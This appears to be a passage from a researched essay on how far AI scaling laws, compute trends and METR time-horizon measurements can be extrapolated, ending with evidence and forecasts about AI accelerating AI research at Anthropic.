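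Other teams have confirmed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. But Besiroglu and colleagues note that the best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on data quality, with better data favouring a lower ratio. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

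### Can anyone derive the law?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups scaling laws with simple empirical laws such as Kepler's and Boyle's. As with those laws, a derivation could show where scaling laws stop holding.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have derived the exponent for data, in the case where data and not size or compute is the limit. They start from two measurable properties of text. The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as *n*^−γ, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The correlation between two tokens also weakens with the distance between them, as *n*^−β. (This β is not the one in Hoffmann's formula.)

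The derivation has three steps:

1. In a dataset of *P* tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about *P*^−½. A model can only learn from correlations stronger than this.
2. Setting *n*^−β equal to *P*^−½ gives the greatest distance over which the model can use earlier text, *n** = *P*^(1/2β).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the minimum is about (*n**)^−γ, which equals *P*^(−γ/2β).

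The team measured γ and β on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/2β | Reduction in loss above the minimum from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their error ranges for up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. The theory has no free parameters, in the sense that nobody adjusted it to fit these loss curves. But it still relies on trained models, because γ is too hard to measure by counting words. The team estimated γ from how a well-trained model's loss varies with the amount of preceding text, and several kinds of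 model gave similar values.

This derivation does show where to look for limits. The power law should fail when *n** approaches the maximum length of text the model can take in, because more data can then no longer extend its reach. On WikiText, the correlations also begin to follow a different curve at a distance of about 32 tokens. The experiments stayed below that distance, but with enough data *n** would pass it, and the theory then implies a different exponent, which could not be predicted from the loss curve alone.

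The theory is still far from explaining the largest models. In the experiments, *n** reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading developers train models on trillions of tokens, and those models can take in more than 100,000 at once. Whether the assumption of quick learning holds also depends on the architecture, and the team expects it to fail for shallow networks.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, instead attribute the power laws to general features of current models, so that the exponents hardly depend on the text. In their account, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities makes loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The loss from limited width falls in inverse proportion to width, because the model has to represent more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions. The loss from limited depth falls in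 inverse proportion to the number of layers, because the layers average out one another's errors. Together these give exponents of one-third for both size and data. Changing the architecture or the data would change only the coefficients, such as *A* and *B*.

Liu and Gore show that their formula fits several families of models, including Hoffmann's. But different exponents can fit the same runs. The two published fits to Hoffmann's runs put the data exponent at 0.28 and 0.37, one below a third and one above. Cagnetta's values of 0.185 and 0.141 are well below a third. The theories may apply to different regimes, since Liu and Gore assume that the model keeps training on new text, whereas Cagnetta's team studied models limited by a fixed amount of text. Training the same models on several very different texts at a larger scale would help show how much the exponent depends on the data.

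Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, warn that the shape of the formula could be an artifact of overly constrained fits. They cite Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, who found that a small neural network predicted losses considerably better than Hoffmann's formula. This is evidence mainly against the formula's addition of a size term and a data term. When Barkeshli's team varied only the data, a power law fitted with 50 to 100 times less squared error than an exponential curve in most cases.

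They also found power laws in models trained on random walks through a network of points, although the data contained none. This supports Liu and Gore's view that such laws can arise without power laws in the data. But when the team trained models on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exponents do not depend on the data.

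### Three ways to extend the law

Extending the law to training runs that use more compute but the same recipe has the best support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of Kaplan's paper, said in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that scaling laws are empirical regularities, not laws of the universe. He would bet that they will continue, but he was not certain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that scaling laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

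A scaling law's long record is a good reason to expect the next tenfold increase in compute to lower the loss about as much as the curve predicts. It is a weaker reason to trust a forecast for a thousandfold increase, especially if training conditions have to change before then. Hoffmann and his team projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, but their own runs never used the same text twice. A developer without enough new text has to repeat some, and the original formula does not cover repetition. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 extension that does. They also find that a more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend, extrapolates considerably more accurately.

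In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Hoffmann's formula has no term for this, so its success is not evidence about how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri and colleagues studied that separately in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their scores followed an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training recipe altered only how quickly the model approached the ceiling, while others moved the ceiling itself. With a stable recipe, they could predict the result of a much longer run from its early part, so reinforcement learning can be predictable too, though it follows a different curve from Hoffmann's.

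The formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities, which are what people care about. For example, it puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, but it gives no way to predict that Chinchilla would score 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. The trend also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

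Failing to find a trend can also mislead. One of these studies found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models were too similar in loss. The study that covered a wider range of losses did find one, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first study that scale does not help with BoolQ.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that forecasts a model's scores on 66 tasks. The network used data from the first fifth of a training run, including the model's probabilities for individual tokens and not just their average. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the formula used the true future loss. So part of the unpredictability comes from reducing everything a model has learned to one average. The network is still an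 empirical method, because it doesn't explain why one task improves and another does not.

The S-shaped formula's error was about four times higher on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of familiar ones. The unfamiliar models differed in architecture, size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. The data is a likely cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same loss and the same training data had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and training settings. A forecast of abilities from loss is therefore more reliable when the developer scales up with the same data than when the next model trains on different data.

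## How far can trends in compute and capability be extended?

A neural scaling law relates loss to compute but doesn't include time. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, forecasters add a trend over time, usually the growth in compute for the largest training runs. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Six more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 2.4 million. But *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models doubled only every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, or about 8,000-fold in six years.

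A forecast based on OpenAI's rate would have been too high by a factor of nearly 300, while a forecast that growth would stop in 2018 would have been too low by a factor of about 8,000. OpenAI's rate was faster partly because its series began with AlexNet, an image classifier that its makers trained on two graphics cards. Developers could at first gain a lot just by using more chips, but this source of growth could not last.

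### What limits training compute

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* replaces the bare trend with its causes. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined four things that might prevent this from continuing:

- electric power;
- the capacity to manufacture chips;
- the supply of training data;
- latency, meaning delays that extra chips cannot remove, because training steps have to run in order and the chips must exchange results.

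The lowest limit determines how large a training run can be. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder describes this as 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and names power and chips as the biggest obstacles. At fourfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years, so a developer that kept to the trend after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would get there in late 2029. The analysis therefore supports extending the trend to about 2030, but not much further.

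Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth could continue until 2030. According to the report, the most likely causes of a change are investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could speed growth up.

Recent data make it less likely that fourfold annual growth will last. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the share of new chips each one needs would rise 1.6-fold a year, or more than tenfold in five years.

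Money also limits how long compute can keep growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would take its spending from about $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in annual revenue.

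Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a cluster of about 100,000 chips typically takes one to two years, but that Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. An increase that recently took six years would then take 20 to 25 years.

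### Measuring the time horizon

The best-known trend in what AI systems can do comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, *t*. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

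*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

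METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against the models' release dates, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on which models are included. The last column of the table extends each rate for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, a model of November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes:

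| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks shortened it by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raising GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the trend depends partly on how the models improve and partly on the set of tasks METR happened to collect, which is a collocation in Mill's sense.

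The faster recent growth may also have had a temporary cause. While reinforcement learning makes up a small share of spending on compute, developers can scale it up much faster than their total compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it had few left. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. The measure reached its limit before the trend had visibly slowed, so if the published horizons now stopped rising, this would not show that the models had stopped improving.

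### Forecasts that missed in both directions

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon of any AI model would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

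In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had apparently happened within two and a half months of the previous record. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

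Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split up a month-long project. If AI agents can do the same, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects, and the horizon would rise faster than the trend. Cotra thought splitting up projects would work only in part, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

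The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A grading of the scenario's quantitative predictions in February 2026 put real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. By July the pace had risen to 75 per cent, and a predicted year was taking 16 months.

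### An S-curve instead of an exponential

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which each year adds less than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve reaches that point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, so it would level off between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the data used for the fit, and METR estimated its horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate had a wide interval, but the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though measured on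 the revised tasks, makes such a low ceiling unlikely.

Ge and colleagues' more detailed model has held up better. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for its trained reasoning. The product can look exponential as long as a new technology is rising steeply when the previous one flattens. They put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and their forecast diverges from METR's only after July, when METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models properly.

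Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues had identified the same cause, but Epoch AI's results do not show the plateau they had presented as a plausible alternative. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

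METR's main objection to logistic fits is that the early part of such a curve cannot fix its ceiling. If the ceiling is *C*, the curve is

*h* = *C*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *d*₀))),

where *d* is the date and *d*₀ the inflection point. Long before *d*₀, this is almost exactly *C*e^(*k*(*d* − *d*₀)), which is an exponential. Doubling *C* and moving *d*₀ later by one doubling time leaves it unchanged. Even at a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10 per cent below the exponential. METR's revised interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so nobody could have detected such a gap. By the same reasoning, a good exponential fit is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

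### What drives the capability trend

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues tried to link time horizons to a cause. They noted that compute and horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Assuming that better algorithms also come from spending more on compute, they derived that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 196 days to nearly 300. But their model excludes the possibility, which Yudkowsky raised about Moore's law, that AI could speed up its own development without more compute.

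METR has since looked for this effect inside Anthropic, in a study described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay the METR staff but gave them free use of its models.

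The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

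METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore examine the estimate of the speed-up much better than the estimate of how much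 of it is due to AI.

A rise in scores could also be a single jump, like one large shock in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, after which progress continues at the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that the lead might be temporary if Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that those of Anthropic's internal models do not.

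### Extending the new rate

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of research. Suppose that growing compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes about nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten.

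Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But self-reports are weak evidence. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in response to METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The new estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in July.

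The group then extended several trends to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
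| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Everyone in the group now expects this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the member with the earliest forecast gave it an even chance of happening before 2029.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power used for research. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If both inputs rose tenfold, the increase in labour alone would speed up progress 3.5 times, and the increase in compute alone 2.8 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50 per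 cent. If so, the acceleration would be just as large but would depend more on the supply of chips and money.

No longer extrapolating the old rate corrects the error Mill described. That rate held while people did nearly all the research, and METR found evidence that this had changed.

The new rate is still an empirical law, and it is based on only about a year of data. A forecast for the end of 2027 extends slightly further ahead than the data go back, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula most of its expected error comes from misestimating the rate. The AI Futures Project's full model allows for automation to change the rate, which is better than extending a line. But the group could not determine why the model had been so wrong before, so fitting it to the latest figure does not show that its account of the causes is now right. The next few months at Anthropic are probably an adjacent case,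 but a laboratory that does its research without people is not, because nobody has yet observed one.
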